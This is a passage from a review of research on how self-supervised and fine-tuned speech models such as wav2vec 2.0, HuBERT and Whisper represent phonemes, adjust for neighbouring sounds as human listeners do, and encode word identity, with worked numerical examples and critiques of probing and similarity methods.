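Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_j$ are the vectors of two vowels, and $d_{ij}$ is the number of articulatory features, such as tongue height, in which they differ. In a trained English wav2vec 2.0, the rank correlation between predicted and actual differences reached 0.75, compared with 0.2 in an untrained network. With only two dimensions, the map looked much like the vowel chart in phonetics textbooks.

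This arrangement developed gradually and was well established after about 90,000 training steps, when the model had processed roughly a billion words, counting repetitions, compared with the 10 million or so that children hear in their first year. Models trained on French, music or environmental sounds scored lower than English models of similar size, so the arrangement depends on exposure to English, not just to sound in general. Orhan and colleagues also found that phonemes emerged before word meaning and sentence structure, although the model's scores for word meaning came mostly from acoustic similarities between words.

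These results show that models gradually learn to separate the sounds of a language, but they don't show that models learn to ignore differences between allophones. Tongue height and position strongly affect how a vowel sounds, so a model could reproduce the vowel chart by describing the acoustics better. The experiment by Tanibata and colleagues used the standard set of 38 labels, which has a separate class for the tongue flick in *butter*. A perfect probe would therefore separate that sound from the [tʰ] of *tap*, although both belong to /t/.

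Tracking how a model represents the stops in *peak*, *speak* and *beak* during training would test abstraction more directly. If a category for /p/ forms after the model has learned to distinguish the sounds, the stop in *speak* should first lie near the one in *beak* and later move towards the one in *peak*. Testing models trained on other languages, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest, would also help. Aspiration distinguishes words in Thai, so training on Thai should not bring [p] and [pʰ] together. If only the English-trained model grouped them on the same recordings, the acoustics could not explain the grouping.

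## Whether models adjust for context as listeners do

Davidsen-Nielsen's listeners heard *beer* when the [s] of *spear* was missing, which shows that they relied partly on a stop's surroundings to identify it. In perceptual compensation, a systematic form of this dependence, listeners discount the changes that a neighbouring sound normally causes. Researchers have used psychology experiments on this effect to test whether speech models do the same.

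### "s" and "sh" before rounded vowels

Before a rounded vowel, as in *Sue*, early lip rounding lowers the pitch of the hiss in [s] and makes it more like [ʃ].

Kang, Johnson and Finley (2015), in *Effects of Native Language on Compensation for Coarticulation*, tested how listeners deal with this change. They synthesised nine hissing sounds in steps from [s] to [ʃ] and joined each one to each of three vowels recorded by a German speaker: unrounded [a], rounded [u] and rounded [y] (as in French *tu*). Twenty-one native speakers of English and 21 of French heard the syllables in random order and pressed a key for "s" or "sh".

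Both groups answered "s" more often before [u] than before [a]. A hiss from the middle of the range could therefore be heard as "s" in one syllable and "sh" in another, as though listeners attributed part of its low pitch to the vowel. The French listeners also shifted their boundary before [y], but the English listeners did not reliably do so. Since French has [y] and English does not, Kang and colleagues conclude that compensation depends on experience with the sound that causes the change. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive, because the direct comparison between the groups for [y] fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064).

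Repp and Mann report in *Bidirectional Context Effects in Perception of Synthetic Fricative-(Stop-)Vowel Stimuli* that a rounded vowel had a much smaller effect when they put silence between the hiss and the vowel.

### General hearing or knowledge of language

Psychologists disagree about why listeners adjust for context. According to the auditory explanation, hearing exaggerates differences between successive sounds, so a vowel with low resonances makes the hiss before it seem higher and more like [s]. This would require no knowledge of speech. Kirby and colleagues note in its favour that researchers have found similar context effects in infants and Japanese quail. Other psychologists think that listeners work out the movements of the speaker's mouth, or that they learn from experience how sounds affect one another.

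Mitterer (2006), in *On the causes of compensation for coarticulation*, tried to separate the effects of hearing and knowledge by replacing the vowel with a pure tone at the frequency of the vowel's third resonance, which lip rounding lowers. If pitch contrast were enough to cause compensation, Dutch listeners should have answered "s" more often before low tones. Only listeners who were not using the pitch of the hiss to tell the fricatives apart did so. When Mitterer added a vowel before the hiss, which made the fricatives easier to distinguish, the compensation disappeared.

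Mitterer then kept the sound the same and changed what listeners saw. When a video showed the speaker rounding his lips, listeners perceived a rounded vowel and also judged the consonant differently. This suggests that the perceived vowel matters, not just its frequencies. But in a second experiment by Kang and colleagues, English speakers still did not reliably compensate for [y] when they could see the speaker's face.

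Viswanathan, Rinzler and Kelty-Stephen (2024), in *Compensation for coarticulation despite a midway speaker change*, also challenged the auditory explanation. Listeners heard [al] or [aɹ] (as in *are*) followed by a syllable between [da] and [ga]. When one man spoke both syllables, listeners answered "ga" more often after [al]. When a woman spoke the first syllable, this effect disappeared overall, even though the frequency contrast was larger. The question is not completely settled, because an earlier study by other researchers found compensation across speakers, and Viswanathan and colleagues mention a small effect in their previous work with the same recordings.

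General auditory processing may contribute to listeners' compensation for context, but it does not seem to explain all of it. A network's context effects could likewise come from general processing of sound or from linguistic knowledge. If a model that had never been trained on speech showed the same effects, they could not be evidence of linguistic knowledge.

### Keeping the audio the same

Natural recordings are a poor test of whether a model compensates for context. If a model's vectors for the /s/ of *Sue* and the /s/ of *sigh* are similar, the model may have compensated for the lip rounding in *Sue*, or it may represent that part of the sound poorly. If the vectors differ, the cause could be the difference in the audio alone.

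Splicing the same ambiguous hiss into both words removes this uncertainty. If the model compensates for context, the vector for the hiss should then move towards /s/ in *Sue*. Ambiguous sounds are the most useful because context can do little to change a perfectly clear [s]. The convolutional layers can be used to check the splicing, since neighbouring sounds should hardly affect their short frames except near the edges of the hiss.

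### From *cleam pan* to *clean pan*

In casual English, *clean pan* often sounds like *cleam pan* because the lips close early for the [p], which turns the [n] into [m]. This is called place assimilation. Listeners usually still hear *clean*, and Pouw and colleagues tested whether a speech recogniser also recognises the word as *clean*. They used wav2vec 2.0 Base fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed English, without a separate language model.

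A recogniser could recover *clean* either because it has learned that [m] may stand for /n/ before a consonant made with the lips, or because it has learned that *cleam* is not a word. To test which, the team used sentences from an earlier experiment with human listeners. A speaker had deliberately pronounced [m] both in *clea[m] pan*, where the following [p] explains it, and in *clea[m] spoon*, where the following [s] does not. Knowing words would help equally in both phrases, while knowing about assimilation would help only before *pan*.

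The recordings covered 16 words, each in three sentences per condition, with several kinds of assimilation, such as *fu[ŋ] game* for *fun game*. In Pouw and colleagues' full list of transcriptions, the intended consonant appears in 36 of the 48 sentences where the next sound explains the change (75%) and in 19 of the 48 where it does not (40%).

The effect varied by word. Eight words had the same score in both conditions. For example, the recogniser always recovered *clean*, *own* and *green*, and never *tan*, *sad* or *plain*. It recovered the other eight more often when the next sound explained the change. If the next sound made no difference, all eight would differ in that direction only once in 256 times, so the effect is probably real, but it is far from general.

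Word knowledge clearly matters as well. Besides the 40% of cases in which the recogniser restored a consonant for no phonetic reason, it sometimes chose another real word, such as *wept pants* for *we[p] pants*. The frequency of word pairs in the fine-tuning data also correlated moderately (0.40) with the probability of the intended consonant. Frequency does not explain every result, since *mad brother* never occurred in the data but came out correctly all three times, while *great match* occurred about 40 times and came out as *greak match* in two sentences out of three.

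In another experiment, both pronunciations were real words. *A quick ru[m] picks you up* could contain *rum*, or *run* with assimilation before [p], but *a quick ru[m] does you good* can contain only *rum*. Across 38 sentences of each kind, the recogniser output the intended *run*-type word much less often than it had restored *clean* in the first experiment, though still somewhat more often where assimilation was possible. Pouw and colleagues infer that the recogniser's tendency to avoid non-words had raised its earlier scores.

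Adding a sentence that made *run* more likely, *It's best to start the day with a burst of activity*, had no effect on the transcriptions. The average probability of the intended consonant was 0.14 with the sentence and 0.17 without it. In the original experiment, such sentences did help human listeners. They recognised the written word *run* about 20 milliseconds faster when they heard *ru[m]* before *picks*, but no faster when they heard it before *does*. The tasks differ, so the effect sizes are not comparable, but listeners used both the next sound and the meaning of the previous sentence, while the recogniser used only the next sound.

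Pouw and colleagues suggest that training did little to make the model use meaning from distant context, because the training tasks concern individual frames and letters. They also briefly tested Whisper, whose decoder predicts each piece of text from the preceding text. Whisper recovered the intended consonant more often, but the previous sentence made no difference to its results either.

### How the next consonant changes the transcription

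To find where the adjustment happens, the team trained probes on natural English speech to distinguish pairs such as /n/ and /m/, then applied the probes at each layer to the frame where the recogniser had output the consonant. When the recogniser transcribed the word as *clean*, the probes indicated [m] in the early and middle layers and /n/ in the last ones. When it transcribed the word as *cleam*, the probes indicated [m] in every layer.

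The last layer agrees with the transcript, as expected, because the output layer predicts the letters directly from that layer's vectors. It is more informative that the middle layers still represent the sound the speaker produced, because a model that matched whole words from the start might never have represented the [m] as an [m].

The speaker in this study recorded each phrase separately, so the [m] of *thi[m] packet* could differ slightly from the [m] of *thi[m] leaflet*. A further experiment dealt with much of this problem by changing the model's internal vectors instead of the recording.

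Each transformer layer in the Base model has 12 attention heads, which collect information from other frames, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each frame separately. Pouw and colleagues ran the recogniser on *thi[m] packet*, which it transcribed as *thin packet*, and saved the output of every head and MLP. They then ran it on *thi[m] leaflet*, which it had transcribed as *thim leaflet*, and replaced the output of one head or MLP at a time with the saved one. If a replacement changed *thim* to *thin*, that head or MLP carried information that mattered for the decision.

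| Where the replacement took place | Components that changed *thim* to *thin* |
|---|---|
| First consonant of *leaflet* | MLPs in layers 1–5 |
| All of *leaflet* | the same MLPs, with no greater effect |
| *thi[m]* | MLPs in layers 6–12, and two heads in layers 4 and 5 |

The first consonant of the next word was therefore enough to change the transcription, and the rest of *packet* added nothing. The timing suggests that the early layers process the [p] in its own frames, two attention heads in layers 4 and 5 copy information about it to the frames of *thi[m]*, and later layers use that information there. To confirm the role of the heads, the team replaced only the information these heads collected from the next consonant's frames, which also changed the transcription.

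This is direct evidence that a speech model uses information about a neighbouring phone, which probes alone could not provide. However, the replaced stretch was seven frames long (about 140 milliseconds), so it may have included the end of the [m] or part of the next vowel. The team also chose pairs of phrases for which the recogniser behaved as the theory predicts. In several other pairs, the MLPs followed the same pattern but the important heads differed, so there may be no single mechanism for assimilation. Replacing the [l] with a consonant that could not have caused the [m], such as the [n] of *notebook*, would show whether the change to *thin* depends on a lip consonant.

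All these transcriptions come from a fine-tuned model, which learned from spelling to write *clean* however a speaker pronounces it. When the team repeated the probing on the self-supervised version, the patterns were similar in most layers, but the differences between the groups shrank in the last layers instead of growing. The fine-tuned model moved towards the intended sound in those same layers, so the experiment offers little evidence that the model compensates before fine-tuning.

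### Sounds between /l/ and /r/

de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, tested self-supervised and fine-tuned models on a different kind of context effect. English words can begin with /tr/ but not /tl/, and with /sl/ but not /sr/. When listeners hear a sound halfway between /l/ and /r/, they tend to hear /r/ after /t/ and /l/ after /s/. Restrictions of this kind on sound sequences are called phonotactics.

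The researchers synthesised the invented syllables "lih" and "rih" in two voices. They gradually changed "lih" into "rih" in 11 steps, numbered from 0 (a clear /l/) to 10 (a clear /r/), and did the same with [t], [s] or [v] in front. English words rarely begin with /vl/ or /vr/, so [v] should favour neither consonant.

They tested wav2vec 2.0 Base before and after fine-tuning on English transcripts. For comparison, they used an untrained copy and one trained on 600 hours of everyday non-speech sounds. To measure a model's preference, they averaged the vectors over the ambiguous consonant and calculated how close the average was to the clear /r/ relative to the clear /l/.

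In the last layer of the fine-tuned model, the preference changed from /l/ to /r/ at step 4 after [t] but only at step 6 after [s]. Sounds between these steps therefore counted as /r/ after [t] and /l/ after [s], as they tend to for English listeners. The effect was absent in the first transformer layer, so slight differences in the synthesised audio cannot explain it. It appeared around layer 4, remained until the output, and was generally strongest for the most ambiguous sounds.

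The self-supervised model showed a weaker effect that began around layer 4 or 5. The untrained model and the one trained on other sounds did not show it, which suggests that the effect comes from learning speech and not from the architecture or general properties of sound. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema conclude that a model can pick up English phonotactics without learning letters. They also call the experiments exploratory, which is fair because they tested only one pair of syllables in two synthetic voices.

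They repeated the comparison using probes trained to recognise /l/ and /r/ in natural words, and by feeding vectors from earlier layers directly to the fine-tuned model's output layer. Both methods also indicated some bias in the self-supervised Base model, but the similarity measure showed the clearest difference between that model and the fine-tuned one.

### Mandarin tones

Kirby and colleagues looked for compensation in a model trained on Mandarin Chinese. Two of Mandarin's four tones, Tone 3 and Tone 4, are easy to confuse in connected speech. Tone 3 is low, and Tone 4 falls from a high pitch. After a tone that ends high, such as Tone 1 or Tone 2, Tone 3 starts higher and falls, which makes it more like Tone 4. After a Tone 4, which ends low, a second Tone 4 starts lower and becomes more like Tone 3.

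Listeners compensate for both changes. In an earlier experiment, Mandarin speakers heard syllables whose pitch ranged from Tone 4 to Tone 3 in 14 steps. They were more likely to hear a given syllable as Tone 3 after Tone 1 or Tone 2, and as Tone 4 after Tone 4. When they heard it alone, their answers fell in between.

Kirby and colleagues made similar material from two-syllable sequences spoken by 40 people, changing only pitch and duration. This gave about 13,700 sets of 14 steps, or roughly 192,000 recordings. They compared a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 1,000 hours of untranscribed Mandarin with a version fine-tuned on 178 hours of transcribed speech.

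They averaged the vectors over the whole syllable and used the same measure as de Heer Kloots and Zuidema. For a syllable $X$, with the clear Tone 4 and Tone 3 versions of that syllable as reference points, it is

$$\mathrm{sim}(X,\mathrm{T4})=1-\frac{D(X,\mathrm{T4})}{D(X,\mathrm{T4})+D(X,\mathrm{T3})},\qquad D(a,b)=1-\cos(a,b)$$

The result is 1 if $X$ has the same vector as the clear Tone 4, 0 if it has the same vector as the clear Tone 3, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both.

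In the self-supervised model, similarity to Tone 4 did not depend on the previous tone in any layer. Having a previous syllable at all made a small difference, but this did not resemble compensation. In the later layers of the fine-tuned model, ambiguous syllables after Tone 1 moved towards Tone 3, as they do for listeners, but the shift was much smaller. Tone 2 had about the same effect as Tone 4 in this model, whereas for listeners Tone 2 acts like Tone 1.

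Kirby and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish the two tones in natural utterances. Accuracy on new speakers was 82% at the convolutional output and up to 99% in the higher transformer layers. On the two-syllable recordings, the probes did show some compensation, even with the self-supervised model. Their classifications most resembled human responses in layer 8 of the fine-tuned model.

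The probes already showed a mild context effect at the convolutional output, which is too early for the model to have combined the two syllables. Since the targets came from natural speech, they may have kept traces of the previous tone besides pitch, such as differences in loudness. Part of the apparent compensation in later layers could therefore come from these traces in the audio.

On isolated syllables, the probes did not switch from Tone 4 to Tone 3 as the pitch changed. With the fine-tuned model, they strongly favoured Tone 4 at every pitch step. On natural speech they had wrongly chosen Tone 3 more often than Tone 4, so they had no general bias towards Tone 4. Kirby and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that the result may reflect how common Tone 4 is in Mandarin. They add that many speakers end an isolated Tone 3 with a rise, which the test syllables lacked.

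### Why the results for self-supervised models differ

Self-supervised wav2vec 2.0 adjusted for context in one study but not in the other, even though the models had similar amounts of training speech and the researchers used the same formula. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | /l/ and /r/ | Mandarin tones |
|---|---|---|
| What the context affects | which consonant is possible in English | how the speaker pronounces the tone |
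| Recordings | one pair of syllables, two synthetic voices | about 13,700 sets of syllables, 40 speakers |
| Vectors averaged over | the consonant | the whole syllable |
| Similarity, before fine-tuning | bias from layer 4 or 5 | no compensation |
| Probes, before fine-tuning | some bias | some compensation |
| Similarity, after fine-tuning | stronger bias | weak compensation, unlike listeners' |

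Kirby and colleagues suspect that tones are harder than consonants. A syllable's pitch also depends on the speaker's voice, the sentence's intonation and the nearby consonants, so the previous tone is only one of many possible reasons why a syllable starts high. This is plausible, but the probes identified tones almost perfectly in natural speech, so any difficulty must lie in adjusting for the previous tone rather than in representing tones.

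The kind of context may matter more. In the /l/–/r/ experiment, the preceding consonant makes one answer more likely than the other. A model trained to fill gaps can learn such sequences, and applying that knowledge to an unclear sound would produce the observed bias. But both Tone 3 and Tone 4 can follow Tone 1, so a listener has to compensate for coarticulation by discounting Tone 1's effect on the pitch. The targets in wav2vec 2.0 describe the actual audio, including the raised pitch, so discounting this effect would not obviously help the model predict them. It would help during fine-tuning on transcripts, which do not record such changes.

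This would explain why compensation for assimilation and for tone appeared most clearly after fine-tuning. It remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies tested a model on both kinds of context with the same sounds. The fricatives used by Kang and colleagues would make a good test. English allows both /s/ and /ʃ/ before [u], so phonotactics would give little help, and the categories are consonants, so the special difficulties of tone would not apply. If self-supervised wav2vec 2.0 shifted an ambiguous fricative towards /s/ before [u], tone would be the more likely reason for the negative result in Mandarin. Otherwise, the difference between predicting sequences and discounting coarticulation would look more important.

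The formula may explain why compensation appeared in the probe results for the self-supervised Mandarin model but not in the similarities. Kirby and colleagues exclude the clear Tone 3 and Tone 4 from the analysis because they coincide with the reference points, which implies that the references have the same previous syllable as $X$. Anything the previous tone adds equally to all three vectors therefore largely cancels out.

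Suppose that a syllable's vector contains two numbers: its starting pitch, which is 1 for a clear Tone 4 and 0 for a clear Tone 3, and the final pitch of the previous tone, which is 1 if high and 0 if low. In natural speech, a high previous tone raises the start of the next syllable, so a probe could learn to subtract part of the previous pitch. Suppose the probe's score is the starting pitch minus 0.4 times the previous pitch, and it labels the syllable Tone 4 if the score is above 0.3. The results below are for a syllable halfway between the tones, with straight-line distances in place of cosine distances.

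| Previous tone | Syllable | Clear Tone 4 | Clear Tone 3 | Similarity to Tone 4 | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends high | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | Tone 3 (score 0.1) |
| ends low | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | Tone 4 (score 0.5) |

The similarity measure shows no context effect, while the probe's outputs match listeners' responses. The vectors contain information about both syllables, but only the probe combines it to compensate for context. This is consistent with Kirby and colleagues' view that the probes' success may come from their own training with tone labels. To prevent the probe from learning to compensate during training, researchers could train it only on syllables that follow one tone and then test it on syllables that follow the others.

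The example also shows that the formula could miss real compensation. If a high previous tone moved every step towards Tone 3 by the same amount, the references would move too and the similarity wouldn't change. The negative result therefore rules out a change in where ambiguous syllables lie between the two clear ones, but not a shift of the whole range. The /l/–/r/ result is more convincing in this respect. An equal shift of all 11 steps would have largely cancelled out because each series' own endpoints were the references. The preceding consonant must therefore have changed the position of the ambiguous sounds relative to the clear ones.

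Isolated syllables create a separate problem because the probes learned from vectors of complete utterances. In the two-number example, an isolated syllable has no previous pitch, and the model could fill that place with a value absent from the probe's training data. If the value were −1, the score would always be at least 0.4, and the probe would classify every step as Tone 4, much as it did with the fine-tuned model. That failure would be weak evidence about whether the model has a stable category for each tone.

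The comparison with listeners is also less direct for isolated syllables than for pairs. People in the original experiment heard a small set of recordings many times, so they could learn what counted as high or low for that voice. The model processed each syllable separately, and a single short syllable carries little information about the speaker's pitch range. Placing the target after a syllable from the same speaker with a neutral, mid-level pitch would provide that information without favouring either tone. Training the probes on equally short recordings instead of complete utterances would remove the mismatch between training and test.

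## What the surrounding word adds to a phoneme's representation

The vowel /æ/ comes before /t/ in *cat* and before /p/ in *cap*. If a model has different vectors for the vowel in these two words, the difference may reflect the neighbouring consonants, or the model may have identified the whole word and added information about it to every frame. A probe that identifies the word from a frame of the vowel can't distinguish these explanations. A vector that encodes /æ/ and both its neighbours contains all three phonemes of *cat*, so a probe could identify the word even if the model had no representation of words.

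### Subtracting the phonemes

To separate the two, Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, removed information about phonemes from the vectors and checked whether a probe could still identify the word. They used the Base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 and English audiobook recordings with 8,217 different words. Forced alignment gave every frame a phoneme label and a word label. They rescaled the vectors so that each number had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used linear regression to predict a frame's vector from its phoneme label alone. The probe received only the difference between the real vector and the prediction:

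$$\mathbf{e}_t=\mathbf{r}_t-\hat{\mathbf{r}}(\ell_t),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{r}}(\ell)\approx\frac{1}{n_\ell+\alpha}\sum_{t:\,\ell_t=\ell}\mathbf{r}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the vector of frame $t$, $\ell_t$ its label, $n_\ell$ the number of frames with label $\ell$, and $\alpha$ a small constant that stabilizes the estimates. The prediction is therefore close to the average vector of all frames with the same label. Huo and Dunbar repeated the procedure with more specific labels: the phoneme with its left neighbour, with its right neighbour (both called diphones), and with both neighbours (a triphone).

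Suppose a model represents a frame of /æ/ with two numbers. The first depends on the vowel and the next consonant, and the second depends on the word. The table shows what remains of four frames from equally common words after each subtraction.

| Word | Vector | Minus the average for /æ/ | Minus the average for the triphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cattle* | (6, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| *category* | (6, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
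| *captain* | (4, 2) | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| *capital* | (4, −2) | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) |

The average for /æ/ is (5, 0), and subtracting it leaves the information about the next consonant. The averages for the triphones /kæt/ and /kæp/ are (6, 0) and (4, 0). Subtracting these also removes the information about the consonant, but the word can still be identified from the second number. If the model recorded only the vowel and its two neighbours, subtracting the triphone average would leave nothing.

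In a three-phoneme word like *cat*, the triphone is the entire word, so subtracting an average over frames from *cat* would remove the word along with its sounds. Huo and Dunbar therefore left such frames out of the averages and calculated the one for /kæt/ from longer words like *cattle*. When they included these frames, subtracting triphone averages made three-phoneme words much harder to identify.

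### Word identity in single frames

With the original vectors, the probe identified few words from the short frames of the convolutional output. Accuracy rose sharply in the transformer layers and peaked at a little over 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Subtracting phonemes did not change this pattern, and subtracting diphones lowered accuracy slightly more in the earlier layers.

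Subtracting triphones reduced accuracy substantially in most layers. In the best layers, the effect depended on word length. Accuracy dropped considerably for words of three to six phonemes but stayed well above two baselines. Always guessing the most common word of the right length would be correct 14.9% of the time for three phonemes, 0.4% for four and 0.1% for five. Guessing the most common word for the frame's triphone would be correct 50.3% of the time.

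The second baseline is more informative because it shows how well a probe could do given the exact triphone and nothing else. A score above this baseline means that the frame contains information from outside the triphone. Huo and Dunbar conclude that the models gather information from the surrounding speech until any frame of a word is enough to identify the word.

The training task doesn't obviously require a model to represent the surrounding word. Huo and Dunbar point out that a hidden stretch may contain only about three phonemes and that each target describes a single frame, so a model could have learned to represent only a phoneme's immediate surroundings.

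### What the subtraction leaves behind

To check the method, the researchers trained a second probe to identify phonemes after the phoneme subtraction. In layers 3 to 11 of HuBERT, its accuracy fell from 75–87% to 27–29%. Always guessing the most common phoneme would give 11.6%, so some phoneme information remained. In wav2vec 2.0 the results were similar up to layer 10, but accuracy was still 60% in layer 11 and 51% in layer 12.

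At HuBERT's convolutional output, the subtraction made phonemes easier to identify, raising accuracy from 46% to 78%. This can happen because the procedure uses the correct labels. If the estimated average for a phoneme is slightly wrong, the subtraction shifts all frames of that phoneme by the same amount, and a probe may detect the shift. Leaving out one-phoneme words seems to have caused much of the error. When Huo and Dunbar included them in the averages, phoneme accuracy fell below 16% in layers 1 to 10 of both models.

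Triphone averages may have larger errors because they come from far fewer frames. But even if the subtraction had written the triphone label back into every vector, a probe using only that label could not have beaten the 50.3% baseline. Huo and Dunbar also note that the remaining phoneme information hardly varied across the middle layers, while word accuracy varied a good deal, so the two probes probably relied on different information.

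The method removes only differences between averages, so the vectors still contain information about the phonemes. Suppose frames of one phoneme have the values −1 and 1 along some direction, and frames of another have −2 and 2. Both averages are 0, so the method subtracts nothing, and no single threshold separates the phonemes. A nonlinear classifier could still tell them apart by their distance from 0. The word probe was linear too, which limits how much it could use this information.

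The subtraction stops at three phones, which is a more serious problem. *Captain* and *capital* both begin with /kæp/, but the next sound is /t/ in one and a vowel in the other. In the invented example, the number that distinguishes these two words might therefore reflect the sound two positions after /æ/ rather than the word. Huo and Dunbar did not subtract longer sequences because most are too rare to average reliably. They consider it plausible that the models combine sounds over longer distances without forming a separate representation of each word.

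Word boundaries could help to show whether a model represents words or only records a wide stretch of speech. If it only records a wide stretch, a probe should decode a sound three positions away about equally well whether or not a word boundary lies in between. If it represents words, the probe should do better when the sound is in the same word. The comparison would have to control for sounds being more predictable within a word than across a boundary, for example by matching the sequences for frequency.

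It is also unclear how well the word probe generalises. Huo and Dunbar trained it on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating through five such splits, but do not specify whether frames from one spoken word could appear in both the training and test data. Adjacent frames have similar vectors, so a probe trained on part of a recording of *captain* might recognise the rest of that recording without having learned anything general about the word. This matters most for rare words, because if a word occurs only once in the data, a probe can learn it only from other frames of the same occurrence. Using separate recordings for training and testing would remove this uncertainty.

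### Finding words without transcripts

Removing phonemes also helped slightly with word discovery, in which a program finds the words of a language in untranscribed speech. The program placed boundaries where adjacent frames differed most, then sorted the resulting segments into 13,967 clusters. Ideally, each cluster contains recordings of a single word. Huo and Dunbar tested the program on vectors from layer 9 of HuBERT, using settings from earlier work. In the table, the mismatch is the average difference between the phoneme sequences in a cluster, from 0 (identical) to 1. The F1 score measures how many words had both boundaries in the right place, and the R-value also measures boundary quality. A perfect score on either is 1.

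| Information removed | Mismatch | F1 | R-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.162 | 0.513 |
| Phoneme | 0.463 | 0.169 | 0.513 |
| Phoneme and left neighbour | 0.490 | 0.162 | 0.506 |
| Phoneme and right neighbour | 0.474 | 0.160 | 0.502 |
| Triphone | 0.556 | 0.136 | 0.474 |

The clearest gain was in the consistency of the clusters. With two other settings, removing phonemes improved all three scores, again only slightly. Removing triphones worsened all three. Huo and Dunbar suggest that the program needs information about neighbouring sounds, because unusual sequences of phonemes often mark a word boundary.

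The subtraction that produces these gains is not yet practical because it requires a phoneme label for every frame, which a system discovering words in an unfamiliar language would not have.

### Similar sounds and similar meanings

Decoding a word's identity from a frame doesn't show that the model represents the word's meaning. A probe that can tell *dog* from every other word can also learn that *dog* is a noun and refers to an animal, because these facts follow from the word's identity. It can do this even if the model's representations of *dog* and *puppy* share no vector component.

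Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, looked for such shared components in pairs of words that sound similar, such as *dog* and *dig*, and pairs with similar meanings, such as *dog* and *puppy*. They took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and counted two words as near-homophones if turning one into the other required changing at most 40% of the phonemes in the longer word. They then measured the cosine similarity of the words' average vectors in six models, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM.

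Near-homophones had more similar representations than synonyms in every layer of every model. Synonyms were somewhat more similar than random pairs. The order was the same when one word was English and the other was from another language, such as Italian or Swedish. Some similarity between translations is unsurprising, since related languages have many words that resemble each other in sound and meaning.

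Some features of the test make meaning harder to detect. WordNet lists *take* as a synonym of *study* because they overlap in one sense (*take a course*), but in most sentences they mean quite different things. To focus on the meanings of individual words, the team also cut each word out of its sentence for the main comparison and ran the model on the word alone, so the model had no context for working out the intended sense.

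Huo and Dunbar also object that whole-vector similarity, like an ABX score, can miss information that a small part of the vector encodes well. Suppose that sound accounts for 95% of a vector's squared length and meaning for 5%. If *dog* and *puppy* have identical meaning components and unrelated sound components, their cosine similarity is only 0.05. If *dog* and *dig* have unrelated meaning components but a similarity of 0.6 in their sound components, their overall similarity is 0.57. A probe that used only the meaning component would still group *dog* with *puppy*. Choi and colleagues themselves note that the distance between two representations does not show what information they contain.

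The 2024 results therefore show that sound contributes much more than meaning to the overall distances between words, but they do not rule out a contribution from meaning. Huo and Dunbar removed sounds and found that word identity remained, but they did not test whether words with related meanings had similar vectors after the subtraction. A natural next step would be to repeat the comparison of synonyms and near-homophones on the subtracted vectors.

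High scores on tasks that seem to require understanding are not good evidence of meaning either. In one popular benchmark, a model classifies spoken commands by intent, such as changing the language or switching on the lights in a particular room. Classifiers using vectors from self-supervised models are over 99% accurate on it. Choi and colleagues scored 100% with a simple classifier that received only a count of the words in each command and no information about what the words meant.

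### French words that sound the same

In the experiments so far, words with different meanings also had different sounds, but French nouns can differ in meaning and spelling while sounding the same. *Livre* (book) and *livres* (books) are both pronounced [livʁ], and listeners usually tell singular from plural by the article, *le* [lə] or *les* [le]. A recogniser that writes the plural *-s* correctly must therefore use information from outside the noun.

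Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, traced how this information reaches the ambiguous word. They collected 1,000 recordings of French sentences in which an article, pronoun or noun phrase (the cue) shows whether an ambiguous noun or verb (the target) is singular or plural. They compared two large wav2vec 2.0 models with three sizes of Whisper, which has a separate decoder that writes the text. Both wav2vec 2.0 models were fine-tuned on French transcripts, but one was pretrained on 53 languages (XLSR-53) and the other only on French.

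The amount that one word contributes to another's representation is called context mixing. The simplest way to measure it is to look at the attention weights, which determine how much each frame takes from every other frame. But a large weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies is very short. A second measure therefore takes the length of the weighted vector into account. A third, value zeroing, tests the effect directly. In a given layer, it sets the vectors that the frames of word $j$ pass on to other frames to zero, then measures how much the output for word $i$ changes:

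$$S_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal{I}}\left(1-\cos\left(\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_n,\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_n^{\neg j}\right)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of frames in word $i$, $\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_n$ is the layer's normal output for frame $n$, and $\tilde{\mathbf{r}}_n^{\neg j}$ is its output without word $j$'s contribution. Mohebbi and colleagues scaled the scores so that the contributions of all words in a sentence added up to 1.

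In XLSR-53, the cue contributed most to the target in the middle of the network, especially in layers 10, 12 and 15 of 24. In an untrained copy, its contribution was low in every layer. The attention weights alone showed almost no pattern, while the other two measures largely agreed. A probe trained to tell singular from plural targets also improved abruptly around layer 10. The frames of [livʁ] thus gain information about grammatical number that the word's own sounds do not provide.

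To test whether the recognisers relied on this information, the team replaced the cue with silence. The fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 models became much less confident in the correct spelling. Silencing the audio cue hardly affected Whisper, but its confidence dropped sharply when the team hid the written cue from its decoder. Whisper apparently writes *les* first and then uses that text, not the audio, to choose *livres*. It therefore benefits less from having its encoder add information about number to the noun's frames.

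In some of the sentences, the plural is audible at the edge of the target. For instance, *ils ignorent* (they do not know) has a linking [z] before the verb that *il ignore* lacks. Coarticulation with the vowel of *le* or *les* may also leave traces in the first consonant of a noun. These traces could help the probe for number, although the silencing experiment shows that the recognisers need the cue itself. The team also chose only sentences in which every model had spelled both words correctly, so the results describe how the models succeed but don't measure how often they do.

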